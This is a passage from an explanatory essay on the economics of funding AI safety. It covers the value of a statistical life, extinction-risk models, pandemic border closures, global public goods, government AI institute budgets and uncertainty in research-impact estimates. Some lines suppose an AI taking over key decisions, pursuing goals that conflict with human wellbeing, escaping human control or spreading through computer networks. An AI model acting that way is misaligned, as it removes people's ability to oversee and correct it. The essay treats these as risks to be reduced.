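Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions. The probability that the AI's goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start is p₃. If they don't, p₄ is the probability that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If all four are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent.

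Suppose such an AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent. The extinction risk the planner would accept to build it depends on η, the measure of how fast extra consumption loses value that is also used in distributional weights. With an η of 1, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 percent, and at 2 it is about 0.001 percent. The limit falls so sharply because, with an η above 1, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount of satisfaction, which can make up for only a small risk of losing everything.

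If the world is going to build the AI anyway, a planner with an η of 1 would pay up to 87.5 percent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. To remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would pay up to 25 percent. When η is above 1, the planner would pay almost everything.

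These shares barely depend on how rich people are now. For an η of 1, Growiec and Prettner's method simplifies to:

share paid = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g ÷ ρ))

Here p is the extinction risk, C is current consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, g is growth and ρ is the planner's discount rate. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, g ÷ ρ is 10. A share of 87.5 percent then requires C to be about 47,000, which is implausibly large. Cutting consumption to one hundredth of Growiec and Prettner's level reduces the share only to 80 percent, and at a more ordinary multiple of 100 it is 77 percent. The share falls so little because the planner is mostly protecting the future boom, in which people in poor countries share fully in this model.

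In Jones's condition, by contrast, a hundredfold fall in income at an elasticity of 1.5 cuts the share by a factor of ten. An analyst who values AI safety for a poor country using its present VSL therefore leaves out most of what Growiec and Prettner's planner would count. Whether to include that omitted value depends on how likely a boom is and how much of it would reach that country. Growiec and Prettner warn that even an AI that cares about human wellbeing in general could leave large parts of the population worse off.

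Growiec and Prettner's figures measure what safety is worth but not what money can achieve. In their model, a planner pays a share of consumption and the risk disappears. They conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but that follows only if the spending works, which they assume. If every country paid in proportion to its consumption, the United States would pay $17.3 trillion a year, or 64 percent of its GDP, to avoid certain extinction a century from now. No government could collect that much, and the figure doesn't help a funder decide whether to give a particular team $4 million.

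### Protection for one country alone

Some measures protect only the country that takes them. If an AI system helped someone design a deadly virus, a remote island could try to keep the virus out, whatever other countries did. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2017) had estimated when closing the border would be worth the cost, considering both natural pandemics and engineered pathogens.

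A spreadsheet model covers two pandemics in New Zealand. In Scenario A, the virus infects 40 percent of the population and kills 0.275 percent of it, or 12,400 people, half the death rate of the 1918 influenza. In Scenario B, it infects half the population and kills ten times as many people. In the model, closing the border for 12 or 26 weeks prevents every case. Cargo keeps moving, with its crews in isolation, and the main cost is lost spending by tourists, at about NZ$19 million a day.

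For the value of a life, Boyd and colleagues used the method that Kvizhinadze and colleagues developed for New Zealand, with a healthy year worth GDP per head, NZ$45,000. Without closure, the pandemic would cost NZ$14.4 billion in Scenario A and NZ$120.6 billion in Scenario B, counting illness, deaths and medical care. The net benefits of closure, in billions of New Zealand dollars, are:

| What happens | A, 12 weeks | A, 26 weeks | B, 12 weeks | B, 26 weeks |
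|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure works and trade continues | 12.8 | 11.0 | 119.0 | 117.2 |
| Closure works but trade halves | −5.6 | −21.2 | 100.6 | 85.0 |
| Closure works but all trade stops | −23.2 | −52.5 | 82.9 | 53.7 |
| Closure fails and prevents only 10 percent of cases | −1.9 | −3.7 | 8.8 | 6.9 |

The last row also assumes that tourists take 26 weeks to come back. Under the same assumption, a successful 26-week closure in Scenario A is worth NZ$9.3 billion. Trying it is therefore worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above about 28 percent. For a 12-week closure, the threshold is only about 15 percent. In Scenario B, even a failed closure is worthwhile because it delays or prevents deaths.

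The estimate of lost trade is probably too high. Boyd and colleagues counted every lost shipment in full, although farmers can leave cattle on pasture and exporters can store butter and wool until ships return. They also left out the cost of enforcing the closure, which would raise the total, but they expected it to be small.

The result also depends on whether deaths are valued with a health threshold or a VSL. Boyd and colleagues' method values the average death at a little under NZ$1 million, about 21 times GDP per head. A VSL of 100 times GDP per head, the lower of the two standard multiples, would be NZ$4.5 million. At that value, closing the border for 12 weeks in Scenario A with all trade stopped would produce a gain of about NZ$21 billion instead of a loss of NZ$23 billion, but closing it for 26 weeks would still produce a loss.

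A second study by the same group used the New Zealand Treasury's own cost-benefit model, which also includes productivity, welfare payments and tax revenue (Wilson 2017). For the same pandemics, successful closure was worth NZ$7.9 billion in Scenario A and NZ$144 billion in Scenario B. In Scenario A it cost $14,400 per QALY gained, less than a third of the threshold in the first study. Both studies use the same death rates, and most of the benefit comes from preventing deaths, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

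A poorer island would reach similar conclusions at an elasticity of 1, because its losses from closing the border fall in proportion to the value it puts on lives. In Scenario A, New Zealand's benefits are 4.2 times the cost of a 26-week closure. For a country with one hundredth of the income, and with tourist spending and hospital costs reduced in proportion, the ratio is also 4.2 at an elasticity of 1 and about 1.1 at 1.5. Either way, the ratio doesn't depend on the country's size. By contrast, a contribution to global research passes the national test only if the country has a large economy, even at an elasticity of 1.

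When the second study came out, the University of Otago stressed that closing the border works only if the government acts before the virus arrives. The researchers wanted ministers to have the legal power to close the border after deliberating for less than a day. Wilson, Boyd and colleagues (2017), in *Can pandemic threats justify border closure for island nations like NZ?*, add that a government probably couldn't act in time unless it had already designed the procedures. They recommend running exercises, securing support from all major parties and planning how to isolate port workers.

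In an ordinary year, New Zealand can therefore realistically buy a plan. Suppose a Scenario A pandemic has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. With the plan, New Zealand would try to keep the virus out for 26 weeks and have an even chance of succeeding. Without it, the country would not try. Each attempt is worth NZ$2.8 billion on average, so the plan is worth NZ$28 million a year. If it costs NZ$5 million a year to maintain, the benefit-cost ratio is 5.6.

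Using the same value per life, New Zealanders would gain about NZ$430 million from removing one basis point of a risk that would kill everyone. If that cost US$1 billion, or NZ$1.5 billion, New Zealand's benefit-cost ratio would be 0.29. A government that counted only benefits to New Zealanders would fund the plan and leave the research to others, unless the research removed at least 3.5 basis points per US$1 billion. Closing the border would not protect against an AI system that spreads through or takes control of computer networks. For that part of the risk, New Zealand depends on what larger countries fund.

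## Risk reduction that benefits every country

When larger countries fund research that also protects New Zealand, they provide what economists call a global public good. It is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from benefiting. If a laboratory in London made advanced AI less likely to escape human control, Kenyans would be safer too. Their protection wouldn't reduce that of the British, and nobody could exclude them from it.

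Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, distinguish the reduction in risk from what produces it. Researchers' time, computing power and grant money are rivalrous and excludable. Many countries can use the same testing tool at once, but its owner can keep it secret and often has a reason to. Research that makes an AI system easier to understand can also make it easier to improve, so a government may not want to share it with a rival. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that competitors should still collaborate on some safety research, because a malfunction or misuse in one place can cause harm anywhere.

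Where a funder should spend depends on how contributions combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns:

- **Aggregate effort:** every contribution adds something, as when many countries help to write and apply testing standards.
- **Weakest link:** the least protected place determines everyone's risk, so a rich country may gain more from paying for basic monitoring in a poor one than from hiring another researcher at home.
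- **Single best shot:** one breakthrough serves everybody. Three independent teams that each have a 10 percent chance of finding it have a 27 percent chance between them, so each extra team adds a little less than the one before.

The economist Scott Barrett adds mutual restraint, such as an agreement not to build something. In his table, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good*, mutual restraint needs enforcement but no shared budget. Aggregate efforts need both, with industrialised countries helping developing ones.

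### Why the value of life cancels out

Suppose a project costs C and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by Δp. The first country has N₁ people with a VSL of V₁, the second has N₂ people with a VSL of V₂, and so on. Everybody's risk falls by the same amount, so the project's total benefit is:

benefit = Δp × (N₁V₁ + N₂V₂ + …) = Δp × W

W is population times VSL, added up over all countries. It depends on the people protected and not on the project. The benefit-cost ratio is W × Δp ÷ C, and for two projects, A and B:

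ratio for A ÷ ratio for B = (Δp for A ÷ C for A) ÷ (Δp for B ÷ C for B)

Changing the income elasticity, setting a minimum VSL or weighting the benefits by income changes W, which multiplies every project's ratio by the same number. The projects' ranking therefore depends only on how much risk each one removes per dollar.

To see this in numbers, take the two research teams from the first section and add one in a middle-income country. Each lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth of a basis point and needs $2.5 million of computing power, which costs about the same anywhere. Salaries come to $7.5 million in the rich country, $3.5 million in the middle-income one and $1.5 million in the poor one, so the teams cost $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. Their benefit-cost ratios are:

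| Whose lives count, and at what value | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, at $10 million | 80 | 133 | 200 |
| Everyone's, scaled at an elasticity of 0.52 | 27 | 45 | 67 |
| Everyone's, scaled at an elasticity of 1 | 14 | 23 | 34 |
| Only Americans', at $10 million | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.3 |

The poor-country team's ratio is 2.5 times the rich-country team's in every row. If the funder requires a ratio of at least 20, all three teams qualify in the first two rows, only the rich-country team fails in the third, and none qualifies in the fourth. Scaling and standing therefore affect how many projects get funded, but not which project ranks first.

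The result holds only if deaths in the catastrophe are all that matter, or if any other benefits are proportional to the risk removed. Suppose the rich-country team's work also produces software worth $100 million to American companies. When everyone's lives count at an elasticity of 1, the rich-country team's ratio rises to 24, still below the poor-country team's 34. When only Americans count, it rises to 13, above the poor-country team's 8.3. The ranking can also change if the benefits arrive at different times, or if one project mainly protects particular countries. For example, a team that tests whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests in Hausa and Swahili probably protects West and East Africans more than Norwegians.

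### Adding a hospital project

Now add a $10 million programme that defends one country's hospitals against attackers who use AI. It saves 250 expected lives at $40,000 each, which is cheaper per life than any of the research teams. The table compares it with the best of them, using Viscusi and Masterman's average VSLs for each income group:

| How the analyst values lives | Hospitals in a low-income country | Hospitals in a high-income country | Poor-country research team |
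|---|---|---|---|
| Common value of $10 million | 250 | 250 | 200 |
| Scaled at 0.52 | 23 | 195 | 67 |
| Scaled at 1 | 2.7 | 160 | 34 |

In a low-income country, the hospital programme ranks above all three research teams with a common value and below all three with either scaled one. In a high-income country, the same programme at the same price always ranks first. In general, the local project wins if:

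local VSL ÷ world average VSL > local cost per life ÷ cost per life of the research

At an elasticity of 1, the world average VSL in this example is about $1.7 million. The hospital programme's cost per life is 0.8 times the research team's, so the programme ranks first only where the local VSL is above about $1.4 million. The average upper-middle-income country's VSL, at $1.2 million, is slightly below that.

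Governments make this kind of choice too. In October 2026 Britain promised an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute and £130 million for projects to improve the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Much of what the institute learns could help people abroad, while the cyber defences mainly protect Britain. British guidance ignores benefits to people abroad, so an analysis that follows it would rate the institute lower relative to the cyber defences than a worldwide analysis would.

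### Adding up what everyone would pay

W for the whole world is the sum of each World Bank income group's population times its average VSL. The populations below are approximate and recent, while Viscusi and Masterman's VSLs are in 2015 dollars.

| Income group | People | VSL at elasticity 1 | Value of removing one basis point | Share | Share at elasticity 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.4 billion | $6.4 million | $896 billion | 65% | 41% |
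| Upper-middle | 2.8 billion | $1.2 million | $336 billion | 25% | 35% |
| Lower-middle | 3.1 billion | $420,000 | $130 billion | 10% | 22% |
| Low | 0.7 billion | $107,000 | $7.5 billion | 0.5% | 2% |
| World | 8.0 billion | $1.7 million | $1.37 trillion | | |

The total is probably too low for today, because incomes have grown since 2015 and some countries, such as Indonesia, have moved up an income group. The OECD's world average value of life, $2.7 million, would put it at about $2.2 trillion. The shares are more reliable, but they still vary a lot with the elasticity.

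One way to divide the cost is to charge each group of countries in proportion to its benefit. For a $1 billion project, high-income countries would pay $654 million and low-income countries $5.5 million, or 47 cents per person compared with less than one cent. At an elasticity of 1, everyone would pay roughly the same share of income.

A lower elasticity raises the value assigned to poor people's lives and, under this rule, also raises the amount they owe. At 0.52, the low-income group would owe about $24 million, more than four times as much, because the analyst has assumed its people would give up a larger share of their income for safety. A funder can reasonably use a high value to decide whom to protect without using it to decide how much people should pay.

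Other principles would have rich countries pay an even larger share. Blomquist and colleagues note that most of the risk may come from a handful of countries while the consequences would reach everyone. They compare this with the United Nations climate convention, which gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Poor countries also have less to spend on everything else, and Blomquist and colleagues report a worry that safety requirements could slow their development. At an elasticity of 1, low-income countries account for about half a percent of the benefit, so exempting them would cost the others almost nothing.

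### The social cost of carbon

American policymakers have already debated whose deaths to count in climate policy. The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the harm done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a ton from Ohio does the same damage as a ton from Bangladesh, and most of the damage happens outside the country that released it.

The journalist Lisa Friedman reports that White House economists put the social cost of carbon at $42 a ton under Obama, that the first Trump administration cut it to less than $5, and that it rose to $190 under Biden. The figure fell under Trump partly because his administration counted only damage in the United States instead of damage worldwide. *Social Cost of Carbon*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the measure, also describes this change. Higher discount rates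 lowered the figure too.

These changes had the same effect as changing W. Climate rules ranked by tons avoided per dollar stay in the same order whether a ton is valued at $5, $42 or $190, but a rule that costs $30 a ton passes a cost-benefit test only at the two higher values.

Counting foreign deaths is only half of the decision, because an analyst must also choose a value for them. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate, the source of the $190, scaled the American VSL to each country's income with an elasticity of 1. Suppose a policy would prevent 100 deaths in the United States and 900 in a country with one fiftieth of American income:

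| Method | Value of the deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Count only Americans, at $10 million | $1 billion |
| Count everyone, scaled at elasticity 1 | $1.18 billion |
| Count everyone, at $10 million | $10 billion |

With scaling, including the 900 foreigners raises the benefit by only 18 percent. The effect is similar for an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. Americans would receive about 4 percent of the benefit of preventing it if every life had the same value, but about 24 percent if the value of a life rose with income at an elasticity of 1. Counting only benefits to Americans therefore cuts the total by a factor of 24 in the first case and about 4 in the second.

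Since 2025, American policy has gone further than it did under the first Trump administration. An executive order in January 2025 disbanded the group that maintained the official estimates. In May, Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House's regulatory review office, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly require, and to count only domestic effects unless the law requires an analysis of foreign ones. He also told agencies not to put a money value on emissions that courts have made them measure, because he thinks the uncertainties are too great.

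In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the finding its greenhouse gas rules were based on. It argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set emission standards in response to global climate change, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*.

Clark's memo covers only greenhouse gases, but his reason for not using money values would apply at least as well to AI safety, where the size of the risk is also uncertain. Leaving out a benefit because it is uncertain has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero, which is usually a worse estimate than a wide range.

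Some argue that a government should count only damage to its residents, because it spends their taxes and answers to them. Supporters of the global figure often reply that counting foreign damage is in a country's own interest. If every country counts only the damage it suffers, all of them cut emissions too little, and Americans are harmed by the emissions other countries fail to cut. On this view, the United States counts damage abroad partly to persuade other countries to count damage to Americans.

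### Why each country pays too little

If the United States counts only its own people, it should keep funding AI safety until another $1 billion would remove only 0.003 basis points of risk, a reduction worth $1 billion to Americans. If everyone in the world is counted, with an income elasticity of 1 for the value of life, spending should continue until another $1 billion would remove only about 0.0007 basis points. If each doubling of the budget removes the same amount of risk, the best total for the world is about four times what the United States would choose alone.

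Other countries would then have little reason to add anything. Britain has about 69 million people, and at Viscusi and Masterman's VSL of $7.4 million, they would get about 15 cents of benefit from a dollar of spending that brings Americans a dollar of benefit. A British government that counted only the benefits to its own residents would stop paying and rely on American spending, which economists call free riding.

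Asteroid defence fits this account only partly. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States and that its VSLs are also about half as high. Europe therefore pays roughly its share, but both spend far less than their VSLs would justify. She finds that other countries spend no meaningful amount. Public opposition doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey she cites thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

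Sharing the cost fixes the incentive because each country pays less for the same risk reduction. Suppose a $1 billion project would remove 0.002 basis points of risk. Americans would gain $660 million, so the United States would not fund it alone, but the whole world would gain $2.7 billion. If countries split the cost in proportion to their benefits, the United States would pay about $241 million, and Britain would pay about $37 million and gain $102 million. Each country would gain about $2.70 for every dollar it paid, so every country would want the project to go ahead.

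Each country would do even better if the others paid and it didn't, which is why Barrett lists enforcement as a problem for aggregate efforts. Governments can make their pledges conditional on other countries' pledges, or offer to match them, so that a country that pulls out saves its own money but also causes the others to spend less.

Companies face the same problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so developers have too little reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to competitors. It calls public grants essential and suggests that compulsory insurance could also help. If a mutual owned by the AI companies provided this insurance, every company would in effect have to pay into joint safety research.

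Free riding is less likely to explain why governments ignore the best projects. Blomquist and colleagues call an actor a "privileged group" if it has enough resources and enough to gain to provide a public good whatever others do. If a project reduces risk by one basis point per $1 billion, its benefits to Americans alone are worth 330 times its cost, so the United States should fund it even if every other country free rides. If it doesn't, officials more likely doubt the estimate or have other priorities.

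Cost-sharing also works better for alignment research than for slowing AI development. If rich countries pay for the research, free riders merely fail to help. Chevalier warns that if the United States instead slows its AI development, countries that need the economic gains more might speed up theirs and add to the risk.

### What governments give their institutes

Several other governments run institutes like Britain's AI Security Institute. These institutes' budgets are public but cover only part of what each country spends on AI safety. In the table, the British figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight* and the American one from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other three come from Weatherall (2026), *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, which gives them in Australian dollars. The GDP figures are rounded.

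| Institute | Yearly budget | GDP | Budget per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million | £3 trillion | 22 |
| Singapore | A$11 million | A$0.85 trillion | 13 |
| Canada | A$10 million | A$3.4 trillion | 3 |
| Australia | A$7.4 million | A$2.8 trillion | 2.6 |
| United States | $10 million | $30 trillion | 0.3 |

Even Britain's share is only 0.0022 percent of GDP. India's institute is part of a national AI mission, which in 2024 set aside about ₹200 million over five years for safe and trusted AI, or roughly 0.00001 percent of GDP a year.

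The ranking is nearly the reverse of what the theory of free riding predicts. Under that theory, the United States should pay the largest share because it has the most to gain from its own spending, but Britain's share is more than 60 times as high. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need about $660 million a year to match Britain's share. A bill in Congress would give CAISI $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million, which would bring the United States to about Canada's share.

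Private American money fills some of the gap. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant for Resolution is 16 times CAISI's yearly budget, although it presumably covers several years. Estimates of the gap vary from almost six times CAISI's funding for the British institute, in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, to the nearly nine times implied by Mint's figures at October's exchange rate.

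CAISI is constrained by more than its budget. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Unpublished assessments can still inform the American government, but other countries lose a public good that would have cost almost nothing to share.

The five budgets total about $120 million a year. OpenAI alone spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Weatherall. The budgets could easily be worth the money. Britain's pays for itself if the institute's work removes 0.0017 basis points of risk a year, counting only British lives.

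National advantages help to explain why countries pay for AI safety. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues for spending A$100 million a year in Australia, or about A$36 per A$1 million of GDP. Its case rests mostly on what Australia would gain, such as early access to new models, a say in global standards and a larger AI testing industry. Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Mythos, for example, but Australia's did not get the chance. These benefits weaken the temptation to free ride, but countries compete for them, and they are not a reason to fund research abroad.

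The Alignment Project, run by the British institute, comes closer to cost-sharing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists a Canadian research institute and Australia's industry department among the project's backers.

### Reading concern for foreigners from aid budgets

The analysis so far assumes that each government cares either only about its own people or about everyone equally. Foreign aid suggests that most governments are somewhere in between. An extension of Jones's model uses aid budgets to estimate how much a country cares about people abroad, and adds that concern to its reasons for spending on AI safety.

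The extension adds a third option to Jones's model, in which countries choose between consumption and safety. The new option is aid that saves particular lives now. Countries give up some consumption for this aid, so they must place some value on foreigners' lives. AI safety would protect foreigners too, and the extension assumes that a country cares about them as much as it does about the people its aid saves. Most aid has other purposes, so the calculation uses only the part meant to save lives. Including this concern for foreigners raises the best level of American spending on AI safety from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 4 percent. The 1.8 percent is Jones's rough figure, so the extension has the same problems, including the doubt over whether that figure covers one year's spending or ten.

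Four percent of American GDP is about $1.2 trillion a year, almost seven times all the aid that rich countries gave in 2025. The 4 percent figure depends on how much Americans value a foreign life, as inferred from the aid budget. If the rest of Jones's condition stays the same, going from 1.8 to 4 percent requires the lives at stake to be worth about 2.3 times as much. Americans' own lives are worth $3,300 trillion in the model, so the lives of the other 7.7 billion people must add about $4,300 trillion, or roughly $560,000 each.

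An aid budget reveals how much a government values a foreign life only if the government has chosen the budget carefully and the last dollar saves lives at that price. A government that would pay up to $560,000 to save a foreign life should increase its aid until saving another one costs that much. But GiveWell's charities still save lives for about $5,000 each. If the last dollar of American aid saves lives at the same cost, the budget implies a value of about $5,000 per foreign life. Foreigners' lives then add only $38 trillion, and the best level of spending rises from 1.8 percent to about 1.82 percent.

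So the same aid budget can support almost no increase or a doubling, depending on what the last dollar of aid achieves, which can't be inferred from the budget's size. This test assumes that a country values each additional foreign life equally. If it values each additional life less as the number saved grows, as seems likely, aid budgets are even weaker evidence of how it would value 7.7 billion people at once.

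Recent cuts are another reason to doubt that aid measures how much rich countries care about foreigners. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, according to preliminary OECD figures in *AllotNet* (2026). Governments are much more likely to have changed their budgets for other reasons than to have come to care almost a quarter less about foreigners in a single year. Yet cutting the extension's increase in proportion would lower the best level of AI safety spending from 4 to about 3.5 percent of GDP, although neither the danger from AI nor the number of people exposed to it had changed.

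A supporter of the extension can answer that aid spending is too low a measure of how much people care, since voters may not know how cheaply aid can save lives. That may be true, but the evidence that people care more would then have to come from something other than the aid budget. Aid spending can also be too high a measure, because governments use aid to win allies and trade. Counting only life-saving programmes removes some of this distortion, but not all of it.

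If budgets reveal what people value, spending on asteroid defence should count as evidence too, and it is closer to AI risk than malaria nets are. Chevalier's estimate of what the United States spends on it implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. Using that value would cut Jones's 1.8 percent to about 0.18 percent before adding anything for foreigners. She suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or that they may have trouble judging very small risks. If the second explanation is right, neither budget is a good guide to what a country should spend.

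## Uncertainty about how much risk AI safety spending removes

Every benefit-cost ratio for research so far depends on an assumption about how much risk a dollar removes. Shulman and Thornley's figure is more than ten times the one implied by Jones's baseline. By comparison, raising the income elasticity from 1 to 1.5 changes even a very poor country's VSL only about sevenfold. Does the choice of VSL still matter when the effect of the spending is this uncertain?

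Analysts can estimate the effect of research by following the money through a chain of steps:

risk removed = money × research years per dollar × useful results per research year × share of results that developers or governments adopt × risk removed per adopted result

The last four factors are all uncertain. If each could be three times too high or too low and the errors are independent, some will offset each other, so the product could be off by a factor of about 9, rather than the 81 that would result if every error ran in the same direction. If each could be off by a factor of ten, the product could be off by a factor of 100, even though no single factor is that uncertain.

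### From money to research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published commissioned models of the first part of this chain. The models measured training programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as useful as making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. A year of a professor's work counted as ten of these years, and a year of an engineer's or doctoral student's work counted as a tenth of one.

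The modellers started from an imaginary programme that costs $200,000 and persuades ten undergraduates to work on safety. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years:

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million

They then adjusted for ability, the usefulness of the topic, the chance of leaving the field and the delay before the research happens, and subtracted what the participants would have done anyway. Some of the results were:

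| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a top scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
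| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The modellers count one scientist as producing 84 research years in a single year because they assumed the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as useful. Multiplying those assumptions gives 100, and discounting for time accounts for most of the difference.

It is hard to believe that a $5,200 social event was worth more than 6,000 times as much per dollar as Atlas. The modellers warned that the ranking could change with the budget's size, that Atlas had aims besides safety research, and that they hadn't discussed Atlas's inputs with its main organisers. They called most of their inputs first guesses. Readers asked which inputs came from programme data and which from the Center's own opinions, and this wasn't easy to tell from the published models.

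Two of those opinions, about how the value of research changes over time and which topics are useful, greatly affect the estimates. The Center valued research 20 percent less for each year of delay, so six research years in eight years' time equalled one today. For someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, only 0.23 research years in eight years' time would equal one today. The value of a student who will finish a doctorate in eight years therefore differs by a factor of 26 between the two views. The modellers also found that plausible views about which topics are useful could change a programme's value a thousandfold.

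The models stopped at research years because converting those into basis points of risk would have required much stronger assumptions. At the top scientist's rate, $1 billion buys 170,000 research years. For that $1 billion to remove one basis point of risk, each research year would have to remove about 0.000006 basis points, and no experiment could check a number like that.

### From research to risk removed

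A common way to estimate a researcher's effect is to guess how much risk the whole field removes and divide by the number of researchers. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this gives the average effect of a researcher, while a funder needs to know the effect of adding one more. The commenter suggests assuming instead that each doubling of the field's effort removes a given amount of risk.

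If each doubling of the field removes one percentage point of risk, a field that has grown from one researcher to about 1,000 has doubled ten times and removed ten percentage points, an average of one basis point per researcher. The next researcher would remove only 0.14 basis points, about a seventh as much.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities covered the whole chain in its 2023 cross-cause model, which compared existential risk projects with global health and animal welfare. Users entered a range for each uncertain input instead of a single figure. The software then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from the ranges 150,000 times and calculating a result for each draw.

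One of its sample projects was an AI alignment programme costing $8 billion to $28 billion. By default, it had a 97.3 percent chance of changing nothing. If it did change something, it had a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk and a 30 percent chance of raising it, or 1.9 percent and 0.8 percent overall. If the harm would be as large as the help, the possibility of harm cuts the expected benefit by more than 40 percent.

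With these defaults and a future limited to 1,000 years, one user found that the programme averted 154 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 21 for GiveWell's funding bar. But the programme had no effect in more than 99.6 percent of the 150,000 simulations, so fewer than 600 of them determined the average. Under the model's risk-averse settings, which penalise wasted money and harm, the programme's figure fell as low as −56.

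The results became even less stable when the model allowed for a longer future. Rethink Priorities reports that the average swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 simulations to the next, and settled only after billions. Running more simulations reduces this sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the inputs. The model also treated the inputs as unrelated, but if projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would spread furthest, the true average could be hugely negative.

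One critic of the model's defaults thought $8 billion should buy much more than a 3 percent chance of success. The developers answered that the technical problem might be too hard for money to solve, or so easy that the money wasn't needed. Another critic thought the model undervalued the far future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. In the same discussion, Rethink Priorities said users should take all the default assumptions lightly.

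Rethink Priorities has since built a different model, which it uses to divide donations in its Cross-Cause Fund. The fund launched in May 2026 with 14 "worldviews", each a set of moral and factual assumptions with its own weight. Five of the 14 give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes another change, a sceptical setting that gives less weight to the top 2.5 percent of simulated results. The threshold is a judgement call, and Rethink Priorities says that a different one would have changed the allocation.

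The newer model's *Methodology* still lists as uncertain how extinction risk is divided between AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and how far particular projects can reduce those risks. Rethink Priorities accordingly says on its *Cross-Cause Fund* page that it is less confident in the split between catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the allocation. The model also cuts the value of non-AI projects by 40 percent, because advanced AI might make them obsolete. That figure came from informally asking several people who work on AI or on choosing between causes.

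### How large the risk is

If research removes a fraction of the risk, its effect also depends on how much risk there is. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap.

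Other estimates are higher. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Ord's estimate for AI over the next century is 10 percent, though it includes disasters that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery. Some of the disagreement comes from these different definitions.

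A project that removes one thousandth of the risk from AI would reduce risk by 0.038 basis points on the superforecasters' estimate and by one basis point, 26 times as much, on Ord's. The difference could decide whether the project meets a threshold set in basis points per $1 billion, but it would not affect the project's rank among others that remove a fraction of the same risk.

### When the value of life still picks the better project

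Two hospital security projects might have the same cost and the same best estimate of deaths prevented, but one protects people with ten times the income. If the value of life has an income elasticity of 1, that project has a tenfold advantage from the value of life alone. The true effects may differ from the estimates, so it matters how often the favored project is actually better by the analyst's own values.

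Suppose each best estimate is a median, and the truth has a 90 percent chance of lying within a factor of k either way. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that they are independent. A 90 percent interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviation of each estimate's logarithm is:

s = log k ÷ 1.645

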